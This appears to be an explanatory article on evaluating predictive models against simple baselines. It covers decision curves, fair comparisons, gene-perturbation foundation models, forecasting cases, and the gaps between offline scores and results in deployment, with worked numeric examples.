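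Two skill scores are comparable only if they use the same loss. If a baseline's root mean squared error is 10 loaves and a model's is 9, the model's skill is 0.10 on that loss but 0.19 on the mean squared error, because 81 is 19% less than 100.

Ellington and colleagues use a related scale to measure how much of a complex model's advantage a simple one can match:

strength = (simple model's score − trivial score) / (complex model's score − trivial score)

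If the trivial predictor scores 0.60, a simple model 0.87 and a deep network 0.90, the simple model achieves 0.27 of the network's 0.30 improvement over the trivial predictor, so its strength is 0.9. The network was needed for only the remaining tenth of the improvement. This strength depends on the choice of trivial predictor, and equal steps on the scale may not be equally useful in practice.

### Treating everyone and treating no one

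In medicine, current practice is often to do the same thing for every patient in a group. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of men whose blood test suggests a risk of prostate cancer. Doctors routinely send all of them for a biopsy, so a model that picks out the high-risk men has to beat "biopsy everyone". Men with a low test result don't normally have a biopsy, so a model for them has to beat "biopsy no one".

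Net benefit puts the model and both policies on one scale. It depends on a threshold t, the lowest probability of disease at which doctors would treat. For n patients, with TP true alarms and FP false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as true ones. At a threshold of 5% it is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so 19 unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of finding one ill patient. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero.

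If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a classifier raises 80 true and 200 false alarms, its net benefit at a threshold of 5% is 0.08 − 0.2/19, or 0.069. Treating everyone covers all 100 ill patients but also 900 healthy ones, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9/19, or 0.053. The table gives net benefits at other thresholds, with the same alarms.

| Threshold | Classifier | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
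|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.076 | **0.082** | 0 |
| 5% | **0.069** | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | **0.058** | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.006 | −0.286 | **0** |

A net benefit of 0.069 is equivalent to finding 69 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The classifier's lead over treating everyone can also be expressed as unnecessary treatments avoided. Per 1,000 patients, the classifier spares 700 healthy people treatment but misses 20 ill ones, and each missed patient counts as much as 19 unnecessary treatments. The net gain is therefore equivalent to avoiding 700 − (19 × 20) = 320 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients.

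*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a classifier beats treating everyone only if the share of ill people among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. Here that share is 20 out of 720, or 2.8%, so at a threshold of 2% even the unflagged patients are worth treating as a group. The classifier beats treating no one only if the share of ill people among the patients it flags, here 80 out of 280, or 28.6%, is above the threshold. It is therefore the best of the three options at any threshold between 2.8% and 28.6%.

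A model that outputs probabilities can flag more patients when the threshold falls, so its alarms would change from row to row. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one. A well-calibrated model should on average do at least as well as both policies. A model that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone, and one that overestimates it can do worse than treating no one. AUC doesn't reveal this problem. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy.

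A model can also have a high AUC but offer little practical gain over a simple baseline. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its AUC was 0.91 on 894 women. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, while their figures imply 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. That policy did nearly as well because almost half of the women had a malignant tumour. The difference still amounts to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women.

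Using a model may have drawbacks, such as requiring an unpleasant test for one of its inputs. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients doctors would put through a perfect version of the test to find one case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If the answer were 50 for the classifier above, its net benefit at a threshold of 5% would fall from 0.069 to 0.049, below the 0.053 for treating everyone. If the answer were 100, it would fall to 0.059, which is still higher than for treating everyone.

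Doctors should settle the range of reasonable thresholds before looking at the curve, because the choice should depend on how much a missed cancer matters and not on where the model looks best.

Researchers differ on how much statistical uncertainty should count when choosing between options. Vickers and colleagues give the analogy of a person in a hurry, who should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, because net benefit varies from sample to sample. They can both be right, because a hospital that has to decide today should take the option with the higher estimated net benefit, but one that could collect more data first needs to know how uncertain the estimate is.

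### What makes a comparison fair

A common objection to reported gains is that the baseline was too weak. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) gives an example from software that speeds up AI models. One piece of optimised code ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive version the search started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) similarly object that health research papers often compare a new method with an untuned linear model or with no baseline.

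Researchers can set up weak baselines in good faith. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers who propose a method also control what they compare it with. They may pick settings that suit the new method without knowing whether those settings suit the old one. Less careful experiments also take less work and tend to give more impressive results.

Building a quick first model, as Zinkevich advises, is a good way to start a project. But given this objection, beating that model doesn't show that a complex one is necessary. To show that, the complex model has to beat the best simple method the team can build.

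Every method should get the same data, including inputs and test cases. The test cases should come from after the training period. For example, Zinkevich recommends that a team that trains a model on data up to January 5 test it on data from January 6 onwards. The test data should also contain the actual values to be predicted. Sitaula and Opitz criticise studies that smooth share prices before testing, because smoothed prices are easier to predict but nobody can trade at them.

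The learned model and its baselines should also be trained on the same objective. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who judge forecasts by absolute error but train only their own method to minimize it, while training the competing methods on squared error. The competing methods then learn to predict the mean, even though predicting the median would minimize the expected absolute error.

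A model claimed to be faster than a standard method should be compared with it at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers on models for solving the equations of fluid flow faster than standard methods. A standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. If a solver takes 100 seconds to produce a very accurate answer and a model takes 1 second to produce a rough one, the model's time should be compared with the solver's time for an equally rough answer. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, against an efficient solver. Of 76 papers that reported beating a standard method, 60 broke at least one of these rules. Such comparisons also leave out the time needed to produce training data and train the model, which the faster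 runs make up for only if people use the model often enough.

Equal tuning matters because most methods have settings that strongly affect their results. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis found gains of around 41 percentage points over an untuned linear model on three audio datasets. Over the strongest tuned baseline, the gains were between 7 and 19 points. In *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026), tuning removed about a third of a new model's lead on one dataset, but the new model still won. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving the baseline the same attention as one's own method. A handful of tuning attempts per method may not be enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds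 that a search can turn up good settings well before it ranks the methods reliably.

Finally, a team should train each model several times. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so repeating it gives a different model each time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation on a 1,000-question test and found it was roughly twice the usual margin of error for a test of that size, which is 3.4 percentage points and reflects only the choice of questions. A lead of 4 or 5 points from one run of each method could therefore easily be chance.

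Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. Sitaula and Opitz trained six versions of a simple neural network 30 times each. Each version's average error was between 56.16 and 58.79 index points, worse than the 53.16 from repeating the last value. But the best of the 180 runs had an error of 52.99, so reporting only that run could have made the network appear to beat the baseline.

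## What has comparison with simple baselines shown?

In several fields, researchers have found that a simple baseline did as well as a complex model that had looked impressive when evaluated alone. The most closely studied recent case is in biology, where researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the models or the scores.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

The amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene, called the gene's expression, shows roughly how active the gene is. Biologists can use a technique called CRISPR to turn a gene up or down, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so no laboratory can test every combination. Biologists could use a model that predicted the results to decide which experiments are worth doing.

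Several groups have built foundation models to predict the effects of gene perturbations. These large neural networks learn general patterns from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple baselines.

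Their first test used data on leukemia cells in which an earlier team had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted expression for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this five times with different random halves. They used two baselines:

- The no-change baseline predicts the same expression as in control cells, which received no perturbation.
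- The additive baseline adds up the separate effects of the two genes.

Suppose a gene's expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 after biologists turn up gene A, and 5.5 after they turn up gene B. When they turn up both genes, the additive baseline predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5.

Over the 1,000 most active genes, all seven models had "substantially higher" errors than the additive baseline, although the baseline used no data on pairs. The same was true for other sets of genes and for a score based on correlation. To catch any mistakes in setting up the models, the researchers also asked the models' developers to review the code.

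The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They then checked whether the models' predictions departed from the additive sum for those combinations. None of the models did better than the no-change baseline, which flags any gene on which the separate effects add up to a large change. In the example above, it predicts 5.0 where the sum is 6.5. It is right when the combined effect is much smaller than the sum. The models mostly predicted this kind of interaction too, and they rarely identified pairs whose combined effect exceeded the sum.

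Another test used genes that were not perturbed in the training data. One baseline predicted the average expression over all the training perturbations, whichever gene was perturbed. The other was a linear model. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline. The only method that consistently beat all the others was a linear model that also used perturbation data from another type of cell. So the effects of perturbing these genes were partly predictable, but the foundation models' training on millions of mostly unperturbed cells had done little to help predict them.

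The papers that introduced these models had reported better results, partly because they used weaker comparisons. For example, scGPT, one of the foundation models, was tested against a linear model that seems to have predicted no change from perturbing any gene that was not perturbed in its training data.

### Whether the scores were at fault

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversity by Design* that the usual scores reward models for predicting the average. They attribute this to the reference point and to noise.

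Many papers subtract the gene expression of control cells from both the predicted and the measured expression, then correlate the two sets of changes. But different perturbations often have similar effects, because cells respond to many kinds of damage in the same way. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A prediction of only this shared response can therefore score well for every perturbation.

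The table gives an invented example with four measured genes. The average perturbation changes their expression by 2, 2, −2 and −2.

| | Changes from control | Correlation, measured from control | Correlation, measured from the average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 | | |
| Forecast of the average | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.97 | None, since it predicts no difference |
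| Forecast with the specific effect backwards | 1.5, 2.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 0.88 | −1 |

The last forecast is wrong about everything that distinguishes this perturbation from the others, but its correlation on the usual score is still 0.88.

Viñas Torné and colleagues found this problem in real data. They tested three models on ten datasets, and for two of them, scGPT and GEARS, the score correlated strongly with how much of the response the perturbations in a dataset shared (0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS). On the usual score, the average beat all three models on every dataset at predicting the effects of unseen single genes. When the researchers removed the baseline's unfair advantage by measuring changes from the average perturbation instead, scGPT came out slightly ahead, but every method scored poorly.

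The second problem is that squared error can favor a forecast of no change over a repeat of the experiment. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 genes out of 1,000 by 1 unit each. A forecast of no change misses all 10, so its average squared error is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If a laboratory repeats the experiment and uses the result as a forecast, it captures all 10 changes, but random noise adds an average squared error of 0.02 to every gene. The repeat's average error is therefore 0.02, twice that of the no-change forecast.

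Mejia and colleagues imitated a repeat experiment by using half of the cells that had received a perturbation to predict the other half. In a dataset with 64 cells per perturbation, these real measurements had a higher squared error than the average over all perturbations did, because 32 cells give a noisy estimate.

Their remedy is to give each gene i a weight wᵢ:

weighted error = w₁ × (error for gene 1)² + w₂ × (error for gene 2)² + …

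The weights add up to 1 and are largest for genes whose expression under this perturbation differs most clearly from their expression under all the other perturbations. If each of the 10 genes in the example gets a weight of 0.1, the forecast of no change scores 1 and the repeat scores 0.02.

The weighted score has its own weakness, since it gives near-zero weight to genes that didn't respond and so barely penalizes a model for predicting large responses in them. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, raise a similar objection to scoring only the genes that changed most.

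### What a different loss changed

The same weights can go into the training loss. Under ordinary squared error, a network that can't tell two perturbations apart does best by predicting something between them. Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS, one of the models that had done worse than the baselines, with ordinary and weighted squared error. They evaluated it with a weighted skill score that gives slightly less than 0 for predicting the average perturbation. For pairs of genes, the median score rose from −0.07 with the ordinary loss to 0.56 with the weighted one.

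The researchers judged the network on the same measure they had trained it on, which favours the weighted version. But an unweighted correlation over the genes that responded most also improved, so the gain was probably real. The improvement was smaller for genes that were never perturbed in the training data, where the network beat the average only on the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

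The comparison on pairs also left out the additive baseline, which had beaten every model in the earlier study. A follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, covers 14 datasets and 13 scores. On the scores that best separate good forecasts from useless ones, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change forecast and a linear model, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

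The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A model that beats the average has learned something about individual genes. In 2025 there was much weaker evidence that models beat the additive baseline, which would show that they add something to what a biologist could work out from the single-gene experiments.

Researchers also haven't agreed on a score. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that squared error may be more robust because it doesn't depend on the control cells, while Mejia and colleagues reject it because the noise in it outweighs the signal. Both groups are right about the fault they studied. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze list drawbacks for every common score, and suggest looking beyond gene expression to outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. Scores based on these outcomes would be closer to what biologists want to know.

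### Which predictions are already easy

An average over all perturbations can hide where a model helps. In 2026, *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measured how much of the achievable score a suitable simple baseline reaches for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, the baselines came close to the achievable score in about 40% of cases and fell well short in about 30%. In the cases where they fell well short, deep-learning models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response.

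Suppose a model scores 0.10 higher than the baseline on the resistant 30% of cases and 0.05 lower on the other 70%. Its average score is then 0.005 lower than the baseline's, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the model had learned nothing. A laboratory could use the baseline for ordinary genes and the model for unusual ones, provided it can tell them apart in advance. This may be difficult, because the resistant perturbations are mainly those whose effects differ most from the average effect.

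The choice of test cases can also make a task look easier than it is. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examines questions with two possible answers, such as whether a gene's expression changes, or whether it goes up or down. One of its baselines is a majority vote, which gives the most common answer for each gene and ignores the perturbation. This baseline was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated test sets, but its performance fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A model with 75% accuracy on a curated set may therefore have learned little more than each gene's usual behaviour. On the unfiltered data, a method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases did as well as methods based on large language models.

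The amount of data matters too. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the leukemia data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for pairs. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, some models did no better than the baselines, but others did much better. In one cell type, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the average forecast and the limit set by experimental error.

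The most successful models in that study used databases of protein interactions or written descriptions of what genes do. Their predictor simply averaged the results for the most similar known genes, and more elaborate predictors given the same information did no better. The information about the genes seems to have mattered more than the complexity of the predictor.

### Models that now beat the baselines

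The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, described its State model as the first, to its knowledge, to beat simple linear baselines consistently. But in a public contest it ran, almost all of the more than 300 final entries had a larger absolute error than the baseline, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The winning team gave its network simple statistics as inputs, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data, because networks alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines.

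Two models from late 2026 have stronger results. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) presents a fairly simple neural network and tests it on 111 gene pairs from the leukemia data. The network learned only from changes to single genes, and predicted the effect of changing a pair by applying one change after the other. The table compares it with the additive baseline.

| Score on 111 pairs | OCCAM | Additive baseline |
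|---|---|---|
| Correlation of changes from control (higher is better) | **0.853** | 0.833 |
| Absolute error (lower is better) | **0.0123** | 0.0147 |
| Share of the most affected genes identified | 0.281 | **0.283** |

The additive baseline was still better at distinguishing one pair's effects from another's. But OCCAM's advantage in correlation was about twice as large for pairs far from additive as for pairs close to additive, so it does seem to have learned something about interactions.

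OCCAM did less well on cell types missing from its training data. It was the best method at telling perturbations apart, but copying a gene's measured effect from other cell types gave a higher correlation. In one of these types, an embryonic stem cell, all five deep-learning models had absolute errors more than ten times the error from predicting no change.

The other model is Google DeepMind's CellGemma, which Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) present in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. It was trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and covers drugs and immune signals as well as genes. Across 32 tests, it captured 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

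Part of the method is to train on how each response differs from the average. The forecast already includes the average, so the network doesn't have to use capacity to learn it. Wang and colleagues also used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. In the laboratory, some of the selected compounds increased the killing of cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell types. This result is better evidence that the model is useful than a correlation with measured gene expression.

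Other recent work shows that the baselines remain hard to beat. On one widely used dataset, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.267 for the average training response and 0.211 for the best deep-learning variant. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) finds that its foundation-model predictors perform within the range of simple ones. Every method it tests loses most of its accuracy when a perturbation's effect is unlike any in the training data. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that outperforms GEARS, scGPT and State in new cell types. Some deep-learning models now beat the simple baselines, but a biologist can't assume that any particular one will.

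### Earthquake aftershocks

In an earlier case, a deep network only matched a much smaller model. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur from changes in stress in the ground. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the traditional stress measure.

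Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, matched the network's AUC of 0.85 with a two-parameter logistic regression, and reached 0.86 with another small regression that used only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The traditional measure was a weak baseline, and researchers including some of the network's developers had already shown in 2017 that other simple stress measures did about as well as the network later would. *Nature* published the network and, the following year, the criticism.

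The network's predictions were as good as its developers had reported. But a two-parameter model is much easier to check and explain, so a forecaster had no reason to prefer the network.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams predicted the same six outcomes and all reached much the same limit on accuracy. The outcomes were measured when the child was 15 and included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams used data that followed 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9 and contained nearly 13,000 variables.

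The organisers' baseline was a regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 entries were only slightly better than this baseline.

Compared with always predicting the average, the best entries reduced squared error by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A 20% reduction makes the typical error only about 11% smaller, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, and a 5% reduction makes it about 2.5% smaller.

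Different methods also tended to be wrong about the same families, which suggests that the data lacked the information and that a better algorithm would have helped little. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were wrong. They conclude in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) that people should expect life outcomes to be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Before an agency chooses an algorithm to help decide which families to help, it should therefore ask whether anyone can predict the outcome well enough.

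### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, learning clearly beat a much stronger baseline. The official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center come from experts who compare many models and know their weaknesses. The center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. People deciding whether to evacuate can therefore get equally good forecasts a day earlier.

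In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compares the AI model with the official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. Part of one season includes few storms, so the margin is uncertain. On the other hand, the official forecasters can see the model's output, so their forecasts probably already benefit from it.

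Conditions were also better for weather models than in the other cases. Weather models can learn from decades of detailed records, and the same physical laws apply to every storm. They are scored on the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, which is close to what people on the coast need to know.

### What a lost comparison can mean

When a model loses to a simple baseline, the team's next step depends on the reason.

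| Possible reason | How to check | Where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| There is little signal to learn | See whether very different methods stop at about the same score | Life outcomes |
| There is too little data | Train on growing shares of the data and see whether the score is still rising | Foundation models that helped only on larger gene datasets |
| The loss rewards the wrong answers | Train the same model with another loss | GEARS with ordinary squared error |
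| The metric rewards the wrong answers | Score a repeat of the real measurement and see whether it beats a trivial forecast | The repeat experiment that lost to the average |

Checking the metric first makes sense because the other checks rely on it. If a repeat of the experiment scores worse than a forecast that ignores the perturbation, a team can't use the score to tell whether more data or a different loss has helped. The reasons can also occur together, as in the gene experiments, where small datasets, squared error and a poor reference point all favoured the average.

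The aftershock network fits none of the four rows. It scored well and had plenty of data, but a model with two parameters captured the same pattern. In that situation, the team can use the smaller model.

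## Why do better test scores often fail to bring better results in use?

A model can beat every baseline on stored data and still make no difference after launch. A company can check whether a new model helps by running an online test, or A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old system or the new one and compares what the two groups do, such as how many buy something. Companies that run many of these tests can also check how often a better score on stored data led to a better result online.

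### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports a well-known check of this kind at the travel site Booking.com. Researchers there compared 23 pairs of models. In each pair, one model had already proved its value in a randomised test, and the other was a new version. The researchers measured how much the new version improved the offline score and, in a randomised test, how much it improved a business measure such as the share of visitors who book. The offline score was AUC for classifiers. For ranking models it was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

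If offline gains carried over, the pairs with the largest offline gains should also have had the largest business gains, but Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1. With 23 pairs, the standard formula gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the data count against a strong link but are compatible with a weak one. Noise in the business results would also hide part of any real link. The study covered only new versions of models that already worked, so it doesn't suggest that Booking.com could have launched a bad model without harm. Machine learning as a whole tended to bring the company higher returns than its other successful projects did.

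Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. After years of improvements, there may be little value left to gain. A new model may also affect few people because it mostly gives the same answers as the old one. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides about the study. The old model is right for 80% of users, and the new model corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors for another 5% of users. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models differ for only 15% of users, and the new model is worse for a third of those.

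Another explanation is that a team can over-optimize a proxy for the business measure, such as clicks as a proxy for bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but had too many similar options and booked less.

Users can also dislike accurate predictions. PhocusWire describes a Booking.com experiment that showed business travellers the room they were likely to pick. The model was right 75% of the time, yet the person who ran the test had never seen users hate anything so much in 250 experiments.

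Offline scores usually leave out speed as well. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its responses by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of its conversions. A larger model that raised bookings by 0.4% but slowed the site that much would therefore reduce bookings overall.

These are one company's results from 2019. In *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Jugovac (2019) reviewed published field tests from many companies and found the literature scattered and much less clear about the value to the business than about the value to users.

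### A score that predicts clicks but not conversion

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. The team trained a recommendation model on two losses, one for predicting which product a visitor clicks next and one for predicting whether the visitor orders it. They can change how much weight each loss gets without retraining the model. For two weeks in 2024, OTTO split its users at random into five groups, each with a different weighting. Each group saw about 5.3 million recommendations.

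The researchers used two offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model ranked in its top 20. Order density is the share of those products that the visitor then ordered. The table shows the online change associated with a 1% rise in each metric.

| Offline metric | Online result | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
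| Recall@20 | Orders per click (conversion rate) | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
| Order density | Orders per click (conversion rate) | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

A team would have chosen a setting with high Recall@20 if it judged by clicks, and one with low Recall@20 if it judged by conversion rate. At OTTO, the setting with high Recall@20 sold more. If clicks rise by 0.9% and orders per click fall by 0.2%, orders rise by about 0.7%. But in a shop where the same rise in clicks came with a 1.5% fall in orders per click, orders would fall by about 0.6%. A company has to measure this trade-off between clicks and orders per click on its own customers.

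All five groups used the same model, so the results describe only one trade-off between clicks and orders. A different model might raise Recall@20 without lowering the conversion rate. Two of the intervals are so wide because orders are rare and the groups' conversion rates differed only in the fourth decimal place.

The link between offline and online results can also depend on a model's place in a larger system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compares offline metrics with revenue at two stages of an advertising system: matching, which finds candidate ads, and pre-ranking, which narrows them down. The metrics generally tracked revenue more closely in pre-ranking than in matching. When several routes supply candidates, improving the model on one route may make little difference, and the paper recommends keeping a dominant route.

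### Better diagnosis, worse decisions

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, found a gap between test scores and results in the search for new materials, where customers' tastes play no part. A fast model ranks candidate crystals by predicted energy within each chemical system, a group of crystals made from the same elements. Scientists then check the most promising ones with DFT, a slow physics calculation. The success measure is the share of DFT calculations they avoid while still finding, say, 95% of the crystals that are stable or nearly so.

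The researchers used 10 DFT results per system to correct a model's predictions. They scored each correction by how often the corrected predictions put two crystals in the right order, including pairs from different systems. Adding a constant to all predictions in a system raised this score by about 1.5 percentage points but saved no additional calculations, because it can't change the order within the system. Correcting separately for each element raised the score by more than 3 points but reduced the share of calculations avoided by 3.3 points for one model and 2.2 for another.

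Next they used the 10 results to detect systems that a model ranks badly, so that scientists could check every crystal in those systems. The test detected about 85% of the bad cases with almost no false alarms. But scientists had to run it in all 15 systems, and only one of them needed it. When the goal was to find 90% of the near-stable crystals, the test used more calculations than it saved for all three models. When the goal was 95%, it saved calculations on average for two models, but not reliably, because it sometimes missed the one bad system.

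To find out why, Sevi and Laulainen calculated what would happen if scientists could always pick the model that ranked each system most accurately. The share of calculations avoided was still 3.7 points lower than with the best single model used for every system. Ranking accuracy counts every pair of crystals equally, but the number of calculations avoided depends mainly on the order of the most stable ones.

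When the models instead ranked crystals by their predicted distance from stability, perfect knowledge of their accuracy did help, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. But the effort of obtaining that knowledge outweighed the benefit. With more test calculations, the researchers chose the right model more often, yet the net saving fell. The study is small and retrospective. In a separate test on 250 systems, a related policy made almost no difference either way.

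An overall score can similarly mislead a firm choosing between general-purpose AI models. Suppose one model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark and 50% on a report-writing benchmark, while another scores 70% on both. If the overall score is the average of the two benchmarks, both models get 70%, but a firm that mainly needs reports would do better with the second.

### Who will leave, and whom an offer would keep

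A model can predict an outcome perfectly and still be little help in changing it. Suppose a phone company knows exactly how likely each customer is to leave, and can send a discount to 100 of them. Each offer costs the company 10, and each customer it keeps is worth 100. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Kept per 100 offers | Net gain |
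|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry about poor coverage | 80% | 78% | 2 | −800 |
| Comparing prices | 40% | 20% | 20 | +1,000 |
| Content | 5% | 5% | 0 | −1,000 |
| Have forgotten their subscription | 10% | 25% | −15 | −2,500 |

If the company sends its offers to the customers most likely to leave, it picks the angry ones and loses 800. Customers who have forgotten their subscription are worse still, because the offer reminds them to cancel. The company needs to predict the effect of the offer, which is often called uplift:

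uplift = chance of staying with the offer − chance of staying without it

No customer's record contains the uplift from an offer, because the company sees each customer either with the offer or without it. The company can estimate uplift by making the offer to a random half of its customers and comparing similar people in the two halves. If nobody in the stored data received an offer, a test on those data can only measure how well a model predicts leaving.

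An offer can have its intended effect and still lose money. *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020) describes an online test in which Booking.com offered every customer in one group a free benefit for booking a stay. After several weeks the effect was clearly positive, but the return on the money spent was negative.

For example, if 100 customers make 10 bookings without a benefit and 11 with it, the company pays for 11 benefits to gain one booking. If a benefit costs 5 and a booking earns 30, the company spends 55 to earn an extra 30. It would do better to predict which customers would book only with the benefit and offer it mainly to them.

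### When a model changes its own data

Stored data were collected before the new model was in use. Once people act on its predictions, their actions change what gets recorded, and a team that retrains on the new records can get better scores but worse results.

Suppose the bakery trains a model on last month's sales with squared error, bakes whatever the model predicts, and retrains it every month. In the first month, the bakery makes 100 loaves a day. With the same demand as before, it sells 80 loaves on 30% of days and all 100 on the other 70%. The model predicts the average, 94, so the bakery makes 94 loaves a day the next month.

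| Month | Loaves baked | Average recorded sales | Model's typical error on those records | Actual cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94 | 9.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 94 | 89.8 | 6.4 | 85 |
| 3 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 4.5 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 3.1 | 102.9 |

Here the typical error is the root mean squared error of a model trained on that month's sales. It falls by two thirds in four months because the bakery bakes fewer loaves each month and still sells out on 70% of days, so its sales vary less. Meanwhile, the daily cost rises by almost half. If this continues, the order will approach 80 loaves, where the model's error is zero and the bakery loses 120 a day. The bakery could stop this decline by sometimes baking more than the model predicts, or by recording when it sells out.

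An accurate prediction can also look wrong once doctors act on it. Suppose a hospital's model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication, and treatment lowers their risk to 10%. The new records show about 10 complications instead of 40, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold. If the hospital retrains the model without recording who received treatment, the new model will predict 10% for similar patients, and doctors may stop treating them.

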